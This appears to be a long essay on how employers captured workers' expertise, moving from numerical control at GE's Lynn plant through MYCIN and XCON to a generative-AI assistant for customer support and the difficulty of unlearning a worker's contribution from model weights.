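Aircraft makers had good technical reasons to want numerical control. ASME's *VAULT // 1958* (1958) explains that planes and missiles had to combine maximum strength with minimum weight, so manufacturers wanted machines that could cut a whole section in one piece, without riveting. In 1951 Lockheed asked for a machine that could control five axes of motion and work faster than any operator. No operator could have made those motions for the equipment to record. With numerical control, a programmer can calculate the path for a part that no one has made, and can change a few numbers when the designer changes a dimension.

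Noble accepts that a recording of a machinist could capture only what a machinist could do, but replies that this was enough for the vast majority of metalworking jobs. Edwards had even thought record-playback could meet Lockheed's needs if people made the recordings from templates. GE sold one system for an aircraft machine of this kind, but its owners soon switched to tapes made by computer. The technical case explains why the Air Force wanted numerical control for its hardest parts, but not why record-playback disappeared from ordinary shops. However, nobody used it in those shops long enough to find out whether it would have been profitable.

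### General Electric's experiment at Lynn

GE bought numerically controlled lathes for its aircraft-engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, and at first paid their operators less than it paid operators of conventional lathes, because it believed the control tape had reduced the skill the job required. The workers struck for 28 days in early 1965 and won the higher rate. They based their case on problems the tape did not account for. Castings varied, tools wore down and programs contained errors, so the operators used override controls to change the programmed speeds and feeds.

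Operators also used the overrides to hold down the pace. GE judged the operation by the share of time a machine ran under tape control, with a target of 80 percent. By that measure, an operator who intervened to save a part could look the same as one who was stalling. Some operators responded by only pushing buttons, and scrap rose sharply.

By 1968 the plant had 52 of these machines, worth more than $5 million, and a team of managers concluded that the main problem was how the jobs were designed. That fall GE started the Pilot Program with seven lathes, 21 operators on three shifts, a 10 percent bonus and no foremen. The operators worked with programmers to correct tapes, inspected parts and improved the tooling. From June 1970 they also scheduled the work and handled the administrative work. Noble reports that output and machine use rose immediately. A General Motors vice president who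 visited in 1972 found less scrap and no grievances. But he noted that GE could not prove any savings, because it had set no firm baseline and the products had changed.

The operators never gained full control of the tape. They could find its faults and suggest corrections, but GE's course for them didn't cover writing or editing programs. The union was also cautious because it did not want its members to take over work that belonged to the planners' union.

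GE extended the program to about sixty people in 1971 but refused to go further or to make the higher pay permanent. A manager at headquarters asked what would follow from giving management responsibilities to hourly workers, "especially in a unionized plant," and whether the company was paying too much. In 1972 the Lynn managers, who still measured machine use by tape time, reported no improvement, and the union objected to the measure. The managers brought back the foremen in 1974 and ended the program in April 1975.

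Noble thinks GE gave up a profitable arrangement to keep its authority. The documents support his claim about authority, since managers asked openly whether they could manage a larger program. The program's profitability is harder to judge, because its own manager had calculated a net saving of $190,000 in 1970, whereas another manager later put its cost at $800,000 a year. The type of lathe did not determine who controlled the work, since GE gave operators control over much of it and then took that control back while using the same kind of machine.

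### Who wrote the programs

Early evidence from other plants supported Noble's account. In an essay reposted online, Noble (2019) cites the sociologist Earl Lundgren, who surveyed larger shops in the late 1960s and saw a dramatic transfer of planning and control to the office. But smaller firms, which made up 83 percent of the industry in 1971, had more trouble affording the equipment. Manufacturers later built small computers into the machines' controls, which let operators write or change programs on the shop floor.

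Two writers in *The New York Review of Books* questioned how far Noble's conclusions applied. B. Kuttner, president of Computer Tool and Die Systems, agreed that aerospace plants had separated programming from cutting, but wrote that those plants had fewer than 10 percent of the installed machines. In small shops, he said, workers were turning from bees into architects, the reverse of the loss Braverman described. James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, admired its history but thought it overstated how inevitably automation deskills people.

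Kuttner was in the business himself, but a national survey partly supported him. In 1986 and 1987 Maryellen Kelley surveyed production managers at a random sample of plants in 21 industries, to compare workplaces that let blue-collar workers program with those that did not. *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990) reports that technology and the product market did not by themselves determine who programmed. Small plants in small firms tended to give workers the most opportunity to program, even after Kelley controlled for technical and economic conditions. *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation* (Kelley 1989) concluded that neither strict Taylorism nor its opposite described US plants well, because white-collar and blue-collar workers shared control. Since managers answered the survey, it may have missed some unofficial changes like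 those Lynn's operators made.

Differences between countries support the same conclusion. In *Microelectronics and manpower in manufacturing*, Sorge (1983) compared the use of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain and West Germany. German plants more often involved skilled workers and foremen in programming, while British plants more often left it to specialists in a separate department. Shop-floor programming evidently did not stop German industry from adopting the machines. In *Capitalizing on New Manufacturing Technologies*, Adler (1991) puts the numerically controlled share of machine tools at 49 percent in Germany, 40 percent in the United States and 67 percent in Japan.

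Two plants may divide the same work differently for several reasons. A small shop making a dozen copies of a part may have no programming office, and waiting for an outside programmer could take longer than the job. A large plant that makes the same expensive engine part for years has more reason to pay specialists and insist on one approved program. Pay scales and union boundaries also affect who does the work, as they did at Lynn.

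Training may matter most over the long run. Germany's apprenticeships combined shop practice with classroom theory, so employers there had workers who were ready to learn programming. Adler counts only about 300,000 registered apprentices in the US in any year of the 1980s, more than 60 percent of them in the building trades. Martin and Beach (1992), in *Technical and Symbolic Knowledge in CNC Machining*, studied 45 machinists, operators and engineers and found that those who had started by learning on the job were less likely to be involved in programming. A manager might sincerely conclude that such workers couldn't program and then give them jobs where they would never learn to.

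### Who may edit a recording

Record-playback was an early, crude form of what engineers now call learning from demonstration, in which a machine learns a task from examples of a person doing it. Noble thought that machinists might have kept programming within their trade under record-playback, because every new part would have needed a new recording. He admits that this is speculation, and GE's project gives some reason to doubt it. GE's engineers made the recordings without the machinists and planned to erase errors, cut out pauses and play the tape back faster than anyone had worked. A machinist may pause to measure a part because the last cut sounded wrong, and an engineer editing the tape to save time could easily remove that pause as waste.

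Workers can have a say over such changes even when their work is rigidly prescribed. Adler found that workers at a California car plant run jointly by General Motors and Toyota set their own work standards and could refine them, though everyone then had to follow them to a tenth of a second. An agreement about recordings, including recordings of computer work, could also give the people recorded a right to approve edits. They would do well to ask for this right early, because they may later have less to withhold. A GE machinist could have refused to record the next part, but a model trained on many people's work may not need a new demonstration for the next job.

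## Expert systems and the people who supplied their rules

A control tape could guide a tool along a path, but it did not record the reasoning behind the path. In the 1970s researchers tried to store reasoning as rules that a computer could apply to new cases, in programs they called expert systems. The main parts of an expert system are a knowledge base, which holds facts and if-then rules about a subject, and an inference engine, a general program that works out which rules apply. Because the two are separate, someone can change a rule without rewriting the program.

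A Stanford University team built MYCIN, one of the best-known expert systems, to advise doctors on treating bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter in the team's book, divides the people involved into three groups: experts who supplied the knowledge, "knowledge engineers" who turned it into rules, and users who would later consult the system for advice. The knowledge engineers' job resembled that of Taylor's time-study men, except that they used interviews instead of a stopwatch.

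### How a doctor's judgment became a rule

MYCIN's first medical experts were Stanley Cohen, the chief of clinical pharmacology at Stanford's medical school, and Stanton Axline, an infectious-disease physician. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that asking them to tell everything they knew was "totally useless," because they were not used to analyzing their own reasoning. Instead, the engineers discussed difficult cases with them, asked them to justify their questions and decisions, and picked out one inference at a time. Edward Shortliffe, a medical student writing the program, could quickly show the doctors what followed from the rules they had stated at each meeting.

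*Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter, shows how a user entered one rule in 1974. The user typed four conditions and a conclusion, then rated the conclusion's certainty at 9 on a scale of 1 to 10. The program stored this as Rule 200. In plain words, it is:

> If a blood culture contains a rod-shaped, gram-negative organism that grows without oxygen and likely entered through the gut, then the organism is probably a bacteroides (certainty 0.9).

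Gram-negative bacteria do not hold a standard laboratory stain, and bacteroides are common in the gut. The program printed the rule back with stain and shape as separate conditions, and the user typed "yes" to approve it.

During a consultation, MYCIN worked backward from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could do so and prompted the doctor for the facts those rules required. Other rules then dealt with treatment. In *Details of the Consultation System*, Rule 060 lists five drugs for bacteroides, with clindamycin and chloramphenicol rated at 0.99 and tetracycline at 0.28.

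To set the certainty of a diagnostic rule, the engineers asked how much more strongly a doctor would believe the conclusion after learning that the conditions were true. In terms of probability, the answer is roughly

CF = (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

where CF is the certainty factor, P(h) is the probability of the conclusion beforehand, and P(h|e) is its probability given the evidence. On this reading, a factor of 0.9 closes nine-tenths of the gap between the earlier belief and complete certainty. A doctor who had given bacteroides a 20 percent chance would raise it to 92 percent.

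*Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's closing chapter, concedes that this justification was flawed. Each number combined the likelihood of an infection with the danger of not treating it, because the specialists were unwilling or unable to give separate figures. It therefore included a judgment about how much risk to accept. A hospital that wanted to be more cautious could not find that judgment in the rules and change it.

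### Why acquiring knowledge was the bottleneck

Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, described knowledge engineers as people who apply AI research to hard practical problems that require experts' knowledge. He had earlier helped start DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds. Its builders emphasized specialized knowledge over general methods of reasoning. When a program's ability depends mainly on the knowledge it contains, progress depends on how fast people can add more. The builders found that this step delayed the rest of the work, and researchers came to call it the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

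The engineer working on MYCIN knew far less medicine than the doctor, and the words doctors use with a novice were too loose for a program. Once they agreed on terms, they worked in a slow cycle. The doctor proposed a change, the engineer entered it and reran old cases to check that nothing had broken, and the doctor tried new cases until another mistake appeared. The team had hoped that doctors could write each rule without looking at the others, but some needed to see similar rules before they could decide how much certainty to assign a new one.

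*The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes a program that would let the experts update the rules themselves. The team built such a tool, called TEIRESIAS, but the specialists never routinely used all of it. Experts seemed to have less time to give as a subject grew more complex, so the engineers remained the go-betweens. The team also had no method for reconciling experts who thought in different concepts. Its best solution was to appoint a knowledge base "czar" to keep the rules consistent. Although the medical knowledge came from several doctors, the czar had considerable control over what counted as the system's view.

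William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, came to doubt what the word "bottleneck" suggests, that the expert already held the knowledge in finished form. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalls that the team had to formulate new concepts and causal models, and so was taking part in medical science. Faster interviews would not have removed the part of the delay that came from working out ideas nobody had yet stated.

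### What a rule leaves out

Clancey discovered how much the rules omitted when he tried to use them to teach medical students. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* discusses a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds in growing bones and permanently discolors the teeth, but the rule included neither fact. The knowledge base also didn't state that E. coli is a bacterium.

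The interviewers were only partly to blame. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they followed, they often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. Skipping steps that stayed the same from one patient to the next made them efficient in ordinary cases, but unusual cases are harder. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981), an earlier version of this study, points out that an expert can break a rule when necessary by reasoning about its justification. If only tetracycline could save a young child, a doctor would have to know the reason for the rule against it to weigh stained teeth against the child's life.

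### XCON at Digital Equipment

Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose the parts of their computers, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. For each order, someone had to add any missing parts and work out how about 90 components would fit together. Digital had tried and failed to write ordinary programs for this task. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott describes how he developed a rule-based program for the task at Carnegie Mellon University. He called it R1, but it became better known as XCON.

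McDermott started in December 1978 with two manuals and several days at Digital, where an engineer named Dick Caruso had already divided the job into subtasks. By April 1979 the program had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. One rule had the program check for panel space once it had chosen a module for connecting terminals and found enough free slots for it.

He guessed from the program's mistakes on harder orders that it had about half the knowledge it needed. He then showed its output to Digital's configuration experts. When they found a fault, they discussed with him which situations made the program's action wrong and what it should have done. Each conversation usually produced several rules, and by the end of September the program had about 750. Special situations had required twice as many rules as the basic task, and the experts mentioned these situations only when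 they saw a wrong answer.

That fall, six experts checked the program's work on 50 recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order and about an hour on most of the others. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and 10 concerned details that human configurers did not normally work out. Digital put the program into regular use in January 1980. According to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of university notes, the program had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, and people estimated that it saved Digital $25 million a year.

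Digital then had to keep the rules current. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway 1987) reports that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half changed every year. Those 3,100 or so changed rules were about four times as many as the whole program contained in September 1979. McDermott and his colleagues had needed less than a year of one person's labor to get the program ready for use, but maintenance on this scale was a permanent job for several people.

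Digital began running XCON without outside help in 1981, so its own staff could change the rules. The rules still performed well but became increasingly difficult to change. Digital had codified its experts' knowledge of how parts fit together, but it also needed people who understood how the program's thousands of rules interacted. It eventually developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it to make maintenance easier.

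### Campbell Soup's retiring specialist

When a Campbell Soup specialist in the cookers that sterilize canned food was nearing retirement, engineers built an expert system from what the specialist knew. In a study of Campbell's systems between 1984 and 1991, Oravec describes the approach of the time as distilling the know-how of people regarded as experts. Talk of "canned experts" and "thinking machines" did much to motivate this early work.

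A company whose specialist is about to retire has good reason to codify what that person knows. Interviews can preserve diagnoses and procedures that would otherwise be lost, and less experienced employees can then consult them on any shift. But interviews are likely to miss special cases that nobody thinks to mention. Digital's experts supplied most of XCON's rules by correcting its output over many months, which a retired specialist cannot keep doing.

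Retirement also affects who can change the rules. An engineer can edit the text of a rule about a cooker, but only someone who understands cookers can tell whether the new version is right. Campbell could use such a system to gain time while it trained a successor. If it relied on the system instead of a successor, it would lose the person best able to tell when the system's answers no longer applied.

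### What knowledge engineers counted as knowledge

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent several years observing laboratories that built expert systems. *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993) reports that the builders counted programming and solving problems as "work", but tended to leave out the meetings, machine maintenance and dealings with colleagues that filled much of their day. They took a similarly selective view of experts' work, asking experts to explain what they did but seldom watching them do it. Forsythe concluded that the resulting knowledge bases were incomplete and that this made the systems fail in real situations.

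In a hospital, a doctor who chooses an antibiotic depends on the nurse who took the blood sample and the technician who stained it. An experienced doctor may know which laboratory results to doubt on a busy night. Doctors entered those results into MYCIN as typed answers, and its rules contained little about the people who had produced them. Forsythe also wrote about the women in computing laboratories, whose contributions often went unnoticed.

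The engineers decided most of this when they chose whom to interview, what to ask and how to write down the answers. Clancey later compared knowledge engineers to priests who receive the word from experts above and pass it down to ordinary people as commandments. He wrote that he and his colleagues had no sense that a knowledge base could belong to its users, or that they might maintain it. Physicians still had some influence. When they complained that MYCIN's questions came in an unfamiliar order, the engineers changed it.

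In *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, Roy objects that Forsythe focused too narrowly on the engineers. Any formal way of representing knowledge commits its users to certain categories and a certain way of reasoning, which biases what they can record. MYCIN supports this objection, since its rule language could not state how two medical facts were related. Better observers would still have had to fit their observations into that language. But people had chosen the language, so the objection is as much an argument for letting experts and users help choose it as a defense of the engineers.

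XCON's success counts against the broad claim that expert systems failed in practice. But its task was narrow, experts could check a finished configuration against definite constraints, and Digital kept correcting the system. Forsythe's criticism applies better to tasks like medicine, where much of the skill lies in deciding what the facts are.

### Cooley's objection and the builders' reply

Mike Cooley, an engineer who had worked at Lucas Aerospace in Britain, thought expert systems would deskill professionals as automation had deskilled machinists. In *Human Centred Systems* (1987), he argued that designers in other fields often copied manufacturing's systems and forms of organization, and that deskilling was therefore spreading from the shop floor to intellectual work, including design. He feared that people would replace judgment with calculation and come to depend on a machine whose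 results they could no longer dispute. He proposed "human-centred" systems, in which the computer supports a person's skill and leaves the judgment to that person.

The builders replied that expert judgment was scarce and often faulty. MYCIN's team had found considerable evidence that physicians frequently chose the wrong antibiotics. In the team's final test, outside specialists compared MYCIN's recommendations on difficult cases with those of Stanford's doctors and students. They disagreed with MYCIN no more often than with the Stanford experts. At Digital, the experts expected XCON to do better than human configurers, partly because it would not make mistakes through inattention. A patient in a hospital without an infectious-disease specialist would have little reason to care whether good advice came from a program's rules or from a person.

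This is a strong case for giving novices better answers, but it doesn't show that they will become experts. The MYCIN team had assumed that its rules would also be good teaching material, but found that they lacked the causes and strategies students need to make sense of them. Clancey later suggested that a better exercise would be to show students what MYCIN could do, then challenge them to find patients on whom it failed and explain why.

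Some of the same researchers also moved toward a design that meets part of Cooley's objection. In a typical MYCIN consultation, the doctor answered 50 or 60 questions and could not volunteer information. In a later experiment with ONCOCIN, the physician entered a treatment plan first, and the program flagged it only if it was significantly worse than the program's own plan. With this design, physicians keep practicing their judgment on every case. It protects their skill better than their control over the standard, because whoever writes the rules still decides what counts as significantly worse.

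Cooley's prediction never got a fair test with MYCIN, because doctors did not use it on hospital wards. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) warned of unrealistic expectations for the field, compared them with actual projects, and offered guidelines for choosing suitable tasks and managing development.

### Why the rules went stale

A rule can become wrong, even if nobody edits it, when Digital introduces a new part, a bacterium becomes resistant to a drug, or a factory replaces a cooker. Someone then has to notice the bad advice, find the rule responsible and change it without breaking the others. People who only follow the system's advice may not notice that it is wrong. The same problem arises when revising trained models.

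Even routine maintenance of MYCIN required medical knowledge. When the team counted how often each rule took effect, it found that some never did. A few of these contained mistakes, such as incorrectly copied conditions, while others covered rare cases that had not come up in testing. Only someone who knew the medicine could tell which were which, so a technician who deleted every unused rule to tidy the program would have removed valuable expertise.

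MYCIN performed well in tests, but its first three years of medical funding ended, and by 1977 the doctors on the project were moving on to other things. The team largely stopped developing its rules and retired them in 1978, partly because the program was too expensive and inconvenient for doctors to use. XCON began with far less proof of its abilities, but Digital had a business reason to keep paying people to revise it.

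MYCIN's builders recorded who wrote each rule and when, along with a justification and references to the medical literature, a precaution that later maintainers could copy. The program didn't use these records in its reasoning, but anyone who doubted a rule could use them to find out whom to ask. *Major Lessons from This Work* also explains that the team never published the rules for doctors and students to use on their own because it didn't think doing so would help them. The rules left out too many causes, and the strategy behind them was never explicit.

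## A customer support assistant trained on the best agents

Medical experts spent months answering questions so that engineers could write MYCIN's rules. Customer support companies can skip such interviews because they routinely store their agents' conversations. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) measured the effects of giving one company's agents an assistant trained on such records, with extra weight on the best agents' chats.

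### The company and its assistant

The company, which the study does not name, is in the Fortune 500 and sells business software to small and medium-sized American firms. Its agents answer technical questions by text chat. Most of them work in the Philippines, and some work for outside contractors. A chat lasts about 40 minutes, and agents spend most of that time working out what is wrong. The best agents tend to ask more questions before they suggest a fix, which saves them from solving the wrong problem.

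A separate AI firm built the assistant on GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI that is far weaker than the models of 2026. The firm fine-tuned GPT-3, meaning that it trained the existing model further on examples from one kind of work. The examples were customer conversations with labels for their outcomes, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long that took. The firm also made top performers' chats count for more. In the usual form of such weighting, training makes the following total as small as possible:

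w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ

Here ℓ is the model's error in predicting one chat and w is that chat's weight. A chat with a weight of 3 affects the model as much as three identical chats with a weight of 1. A further round of training favored replies that expressed empathy or pointed to the right documentation, and discouraged unprofessional language.

Training the assistant didn't require anyone to explain what made the best agents good, but someone had to decide which agents were best. The company judged them by their speed, the share of problems they solved and a customer survey. An agent who spent ten extra minutes teaching a customer how to avoid a future error would have scored worse on speed and might have scored no better on the other two measures. Managers had probably set much of the standard for good work before the AI firm began training the assistant.

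During a chat, the assistant showed the agent suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. Customers did not see the suggestions, and agents could edit or ignore them. When the assistant had too little training data on a topic, it suggested nothing. The AI firm decided how to train the next version. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, updates to the model went to every agent using it.

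### Measuring the gain

The company ran a pilot with about 50 workers in August 2020 and introduced the assistant more widely that fall and winter. Each agent first had to attend a three-hour online session, and only two people taught the sessions, so members of the same team started at different times. On an average team, 5 percent of active agents had the assistant in October 2020 and 70 percent had it in January 2021. The full data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 used the assistant.

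Agents with the assistant solved 2.5 problems an hour, while agents who never got it solved 1.7. That comparison flatters the assistant, because the agents who eventually got it were already solving 2.0. The researchers therefore measured how much each agent changed after getting access, beyond what the calendar and growing experience would explain:

yᵢₜ = δₜ + αᵢ + βAIᵢₜ + γXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

In this equation, y is the number of problems agent i solved per hour in month t. δ covers whatever affected everyone that month, such as tax season. α is the agent's usual level, X is the agent's time in the job, and ε is the unexplained remainder. AI equals 1 once the agent has the assistant and 0 before that, so β is the effect of access. The estimate of β was 0.30 problems an hour, a gain of 15 percent over the earlier average of 1.97. Without the adjustments for individual agents and their experience,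 the estimate would have been 0.47.

Managers chose who went to which session, and they might have sent their strongest people first. To check for this, the researchers replaced each agent's own access date with the date the agent's team first got access. The estimated gain was larger when they used the team's date.

Most of the gain was in speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter on average, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of problems solved rose by a statistically insignificant 1.3 percentage points, and customers' survey ratings hardly changed. But customers' messages became noticeably friendlier, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter.

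### Novices gained and the best agents did not

With the assistant, agents in the bottom fifth of the skill ranking solved 36 percent more problems an hour, while those in the top fifth showed no significant change. Agents with less than a month in the job gained 0.7 problems an hour, and those with more than a year gained nothing. New hires who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 problems an hour after two months, while others took eight to ten months.

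If the assistant was spreading the best agents' habits, weaker agents should have started to write more like them. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers, then compared the lists on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. The similarity between strong and weak agents' writing rose from 0.55 to 0.61 after they got the assistant, and the weaker agents' writing changed more. The best agents' own writing from before and after the assistant arrived scored only 0.67, so the rise is larger than it looks. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, because the topics of the chats may also have changed.

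The study compares only agents with and without the assistant, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from training the assistant on the best agents' chats. GPT-3's general fluency and the links to company documents must have contributed something. So did the experience of the workforce as a whole, judging by the topics on which agents saved the most time. They saved 14 percent on moderately rare topics and about 10 percent on the most common ones. They also saved more on topics they had seldom handled themselves, as one would expect if the assistant let them draw on cases other agents had seen.

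The top fifth of agents solved a slightly smaller share of problems and received slightly lower ratings, and both declines were statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that the assistant's suggestions may have distracted these agents, or that the agents may have accepted an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. Agents followed 38 percent of suggestions on average, and the best agents increased their use of them as quickly as everyone else.

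An experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba supports the distraction explanation, at least in that workplace. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report that the company gave randomly chosen support agents an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Weaker agents again improved most. Agents in the top fifth got lower ratings, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. But these agents used and trusted the assistant less than others did. When they used it, they spent more time away from the chat and replied more slowly, which suggests that it disrupted their routine, not that they relied on it too much.

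Either way, the decline matters for the next version of the assistant, because the AI firm continued to train on top agents' chats. If those agents write fewer original answers, the model has less to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of this, since agents who joined later and used a newer version gained about as much in their first month as earlier users had. A few months may be too short to detect it.

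### What happened when the assistant went down

The assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes or a few hours. On September 10, 2020, an engineer crashed it with a load test, and for a time almost no chats received suggestions. The researchers could use such failures to test whether agents had learned from the assistant or only depended on it. Agents who had only been copying suggestions should have returned to their old speed during these outages, or become even slower if their own skills had weakened.

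When large outages took the assistant offline, agents still finished chats 15 to 25 percent faster than before they had it. Agents who lost it a month after getting it were not much faster than before, but those who lost it after three months were. The improvement appeared only among agents who had followed many of its suggestions from the start, not among those who usually ignored them.

This is good evidence that many agents learned something they could use without the tool, and it counts against the idea that such tools simply deskill their users. Agents may have learned by trying unfamiliar replies and seeing how customers reacted, which is more practical feedback than a manager telling them to work faster. The estimates are noisy, though, because outages were rare, and the chats during them may have been unusual. Agents who follow suggestions may also be quicker learners for other reasons.

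More importantly, the researchers could measure only how long these chats lasted, not whether the agents solved the problem, so a faster wrong answer would have counted as an improvement. The outages were also too short to show what agents forget over months or years. Agents had also kept practicing without the assistant's help, because even on a normal day it made no suggestions in 30 to 40 percent of chats. An assistant that had an answer for every chat would give them less of that practice.

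### What the best agents were paid

Agents generally earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for meeting targets such as chats per hour or share of problems solved. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical agent's take-home pay. Nothing in the study suggests that top agents were paid for the use of their chats, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, so a private arrangement is possible.

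Bonuses would not have paid the best agents for what their chats contributed either. They rewarded each agent's own results, but the value of the best agents' chats showed up in other agents' results. The best agents themselves barely got faster with the assistant, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Managers believed that some workers earned larger bonuses with the assistant, but warned that companies commonly raise their targets once too many agents meet them. A company that ranked its agents against one another could end up paying its best agents less as the others caught up.

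Most of these agents probably based their pay expectations on the job they took, which was helping customers, though one could argue that their hourly wage already covered any later use of their chats. The researchers conclude that an agent's productivity now also includes the training data the agent produces, and that companies may need to pay for it. They roughly estimate that the company could handle the same number of problems with 12 percent fewer hours of work. How to divide such savings is a matter for bargaining.

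### One correction and the five forms it takes

The study follows thousands of agents and does not show what happens to any one person's contribution. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* traces a single hypothetical example, in which an assistant drafts an unsuitable reply and a support agent replaces it with a hardship exception that the company has approved. For instance, the customer might have lost most of her income and asked for more time to pay, and the draft might have refused her.

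The correction can end up in two places. The first, which the paper calls the context layer, consists of material that software gives a model while it runs, such as prompts, example answers, stored memories and the written packages of instructions known as skill files, along with logs and other records of use. People can usually open and read these. The second, the parameter layer, consists of the numbers inside a model that training has adjusted. These numbers, called weights, determine what the model produces, but nobody can find the sentence about hardship by reading them.

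The correction begins as a log entry containing the draft, the agent's reply and the agent's identity. A quality team reviews it and approves it as an exemplar, an answer to imitate in similar cases. Software indexes the exemplar by meaning, and when another customer mentions losing a job, it retrieves the exemplar and gives it to the model with the new question. The agent's judgment now affects other customers, although no model has been trained on it.

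Engineers can also turn the correction into a preference pair, which marks the agent's reply as better than the draft but does not include her reasons. If she made the exception partly because this customer had always paid on time, and neither reply mentions that, a model trained on the pair will learn only that leniency was better than refusal.

Next, engineers use thousands of pairs to train an adapter, a small set of additional weights attached to a larger model. In the common low-rank kind, the model's original table of weights W stays as it is, and training produces two much thinner tables, B and A, whose product is added to it:

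W′ = W + BA

During training, every pair of replies adjusts the same numbers in B and A, making the preferred reply more probable and the rejected one less so. Finally, the company builds the adapter into its next assistant, or trains that assistant on the current one's answers. The new model may then be lenient in hardship cases even though its developers have never seen the agent's reply.

The paper sorts these steps into four kinds of transformation. Replicative steps copy the contribution, derivative steps interpret or condense it, parametric steps absorb it into weights, and propagative steps reproduce the resulting ability in another system. Some steps are hard to classify, such as the quality team's work, which is derivative in the paper's text but replicative in the caption to its diagram. Either could be right, depending on whether the reviewers rewrite the reply or only approve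 it.

| Form of the correction | Layer and transformation | Can the company trace it to the agent? | Can it separate the agent's part? | Can it withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry | Context, replicative | Yes, if the log identifies her | Yes | Yes, if it can find every copy |
| Exemplar | Context, derivative | Only with a link back to the log | The item, yes, but reviewers' wording may be mixed in | Yes, along with its index entry and any summaries |
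| Preference pair | Context, derivative | Only with a link back to the log | Yes, as one item in a dataset | Yes, until training uses it |
| Tuned adapter | Parameter, parametric | Roughly, from training records | No | Only by deleting or retraining the whole adapter |
| Successor model | Parameter, propagative | Only with records covering every model in between | No | Deleting the source may change nothing |

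### Why the company cannot simply delete it from the weights

Training runs through the examples in small batches. After each batch it changes the weights slightly, in the direction that reduces the error:

θ_new = θ_old − η∇ℓ(x, θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights that training can adjust, x for the examples in the batch, ∇ℓ for the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. The step for the hardship correction depends on how earlier examples changed the weights. Every later step starts from weights that the correction has altered, so subtracting that step afterward would not produce the model the company would have had without the agent.

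Developers can be certain of removing an example if they train the model again without it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) judges this computationally infeasible for large language models. Developers can divide the training data into parts and save intermediate versions of the model so that they repeat only some of the training, but the survey considers the resources this requires prohibitive too. Retraining an adapter takes much less computation. A company that had kept its preference pairs, with agents' names attached, could drop one agent's pairs and train the adapter again. The company would still have to deal with any later model built from the old adapter.

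Other methods, known as approximate unlearning, adjust the finished model until it behaves as though it had never been trained on the data. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested eleven of them. They checked whether the model forgot the data and kept its other abilities, whether outsiders could tell what was missing, and whether the provider could offer evidence of the deletion. No method passed all four tests. One made the model forget the data and preserved its other abilities, but left signs of the deletion that outsiders could detect. Another hid the deletion well but damaged the rest of the model.

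Tiwary and colleagues then added two steps of their own, which improved most of the results. Their last step, however, uses the original model to draft each answer and rejects drafts that draw on the deleted material. A company that adopted this method would still own and run the model that had learned from the worker, with a filter on its answers. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, call blocking an output "behavioral suppression" and do not count it as removal, because the influence may still be recoverable. They add that even a successful test of the model does not cover the copies in search indexes and agents' memories, which can bring the material back.

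An agent's judgment is probably harder to remove from a trained model than her phone number. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes private details about different people as largely separate inside a model, whereas removing other kinds of facts often disturbs related ones. A sense of when to be lenient overlaps with everything else the model has learned about payments and complaints, which the company would want to keep. The paper also cites work in which supposedly forgotten knowledge partly returned when researchers stored the model's weights less precisely.

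This matters to companies too. If this one ends its hardship exception next year, it can delete the exemplar in a minute, much as Digital's staff could change a rule in XCON. But it cannot look up the exception in the model's weights, so it would have to train the model on new examples and then test whether the old leniency remains.

### Whether "capture" is the right word

The agent in the example keeps all her skills when she leaves. A machinist whose employer moved the planning to another office lost the chance to use his judgment, but support agents at the company in the study still ran their own chats. If "capture" means that the employer now has something the worker lacks, the word seems wrong for the know-how itself, which the employer has only copied.

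It is also hard to say how much of the correction was hers. The company wrote the hardship policy and approved the exception, a quality team checked her reply, and colleagues had presumably taught her how such cases usually go. She recognized that the policy applied to this customer. That took few words, but it required the skill that Ryle's chess novice lacked, which was knowing which maxim fits the position.

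Novices also have a claim. They became competent months sooner, their customers were calmer, and those with less than six months in the job were less likely to quit. Keeping the best agents' methods out of the assistant would have protected those agents at the expense of colleagues who mostly had less experience.

Cullen, Li and Li (2025) argue in *Labor as Capital* that employers used to rent expertise for as long as they employed the expert, and that recording it lets them turn it into capital they own. In their model, workers reveal knowledge k in a first period, and the firm trains an AI system on it. In the second period, the system yields output α(k) even if the firm and the expert fail to agree on a wage. This output can come from the system alone or from a less skilled worker who uses it, as in the support study. Because the firm then has less to lose if negotiations fail, the expert's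 wage falls, even though the expert knows as much as before.

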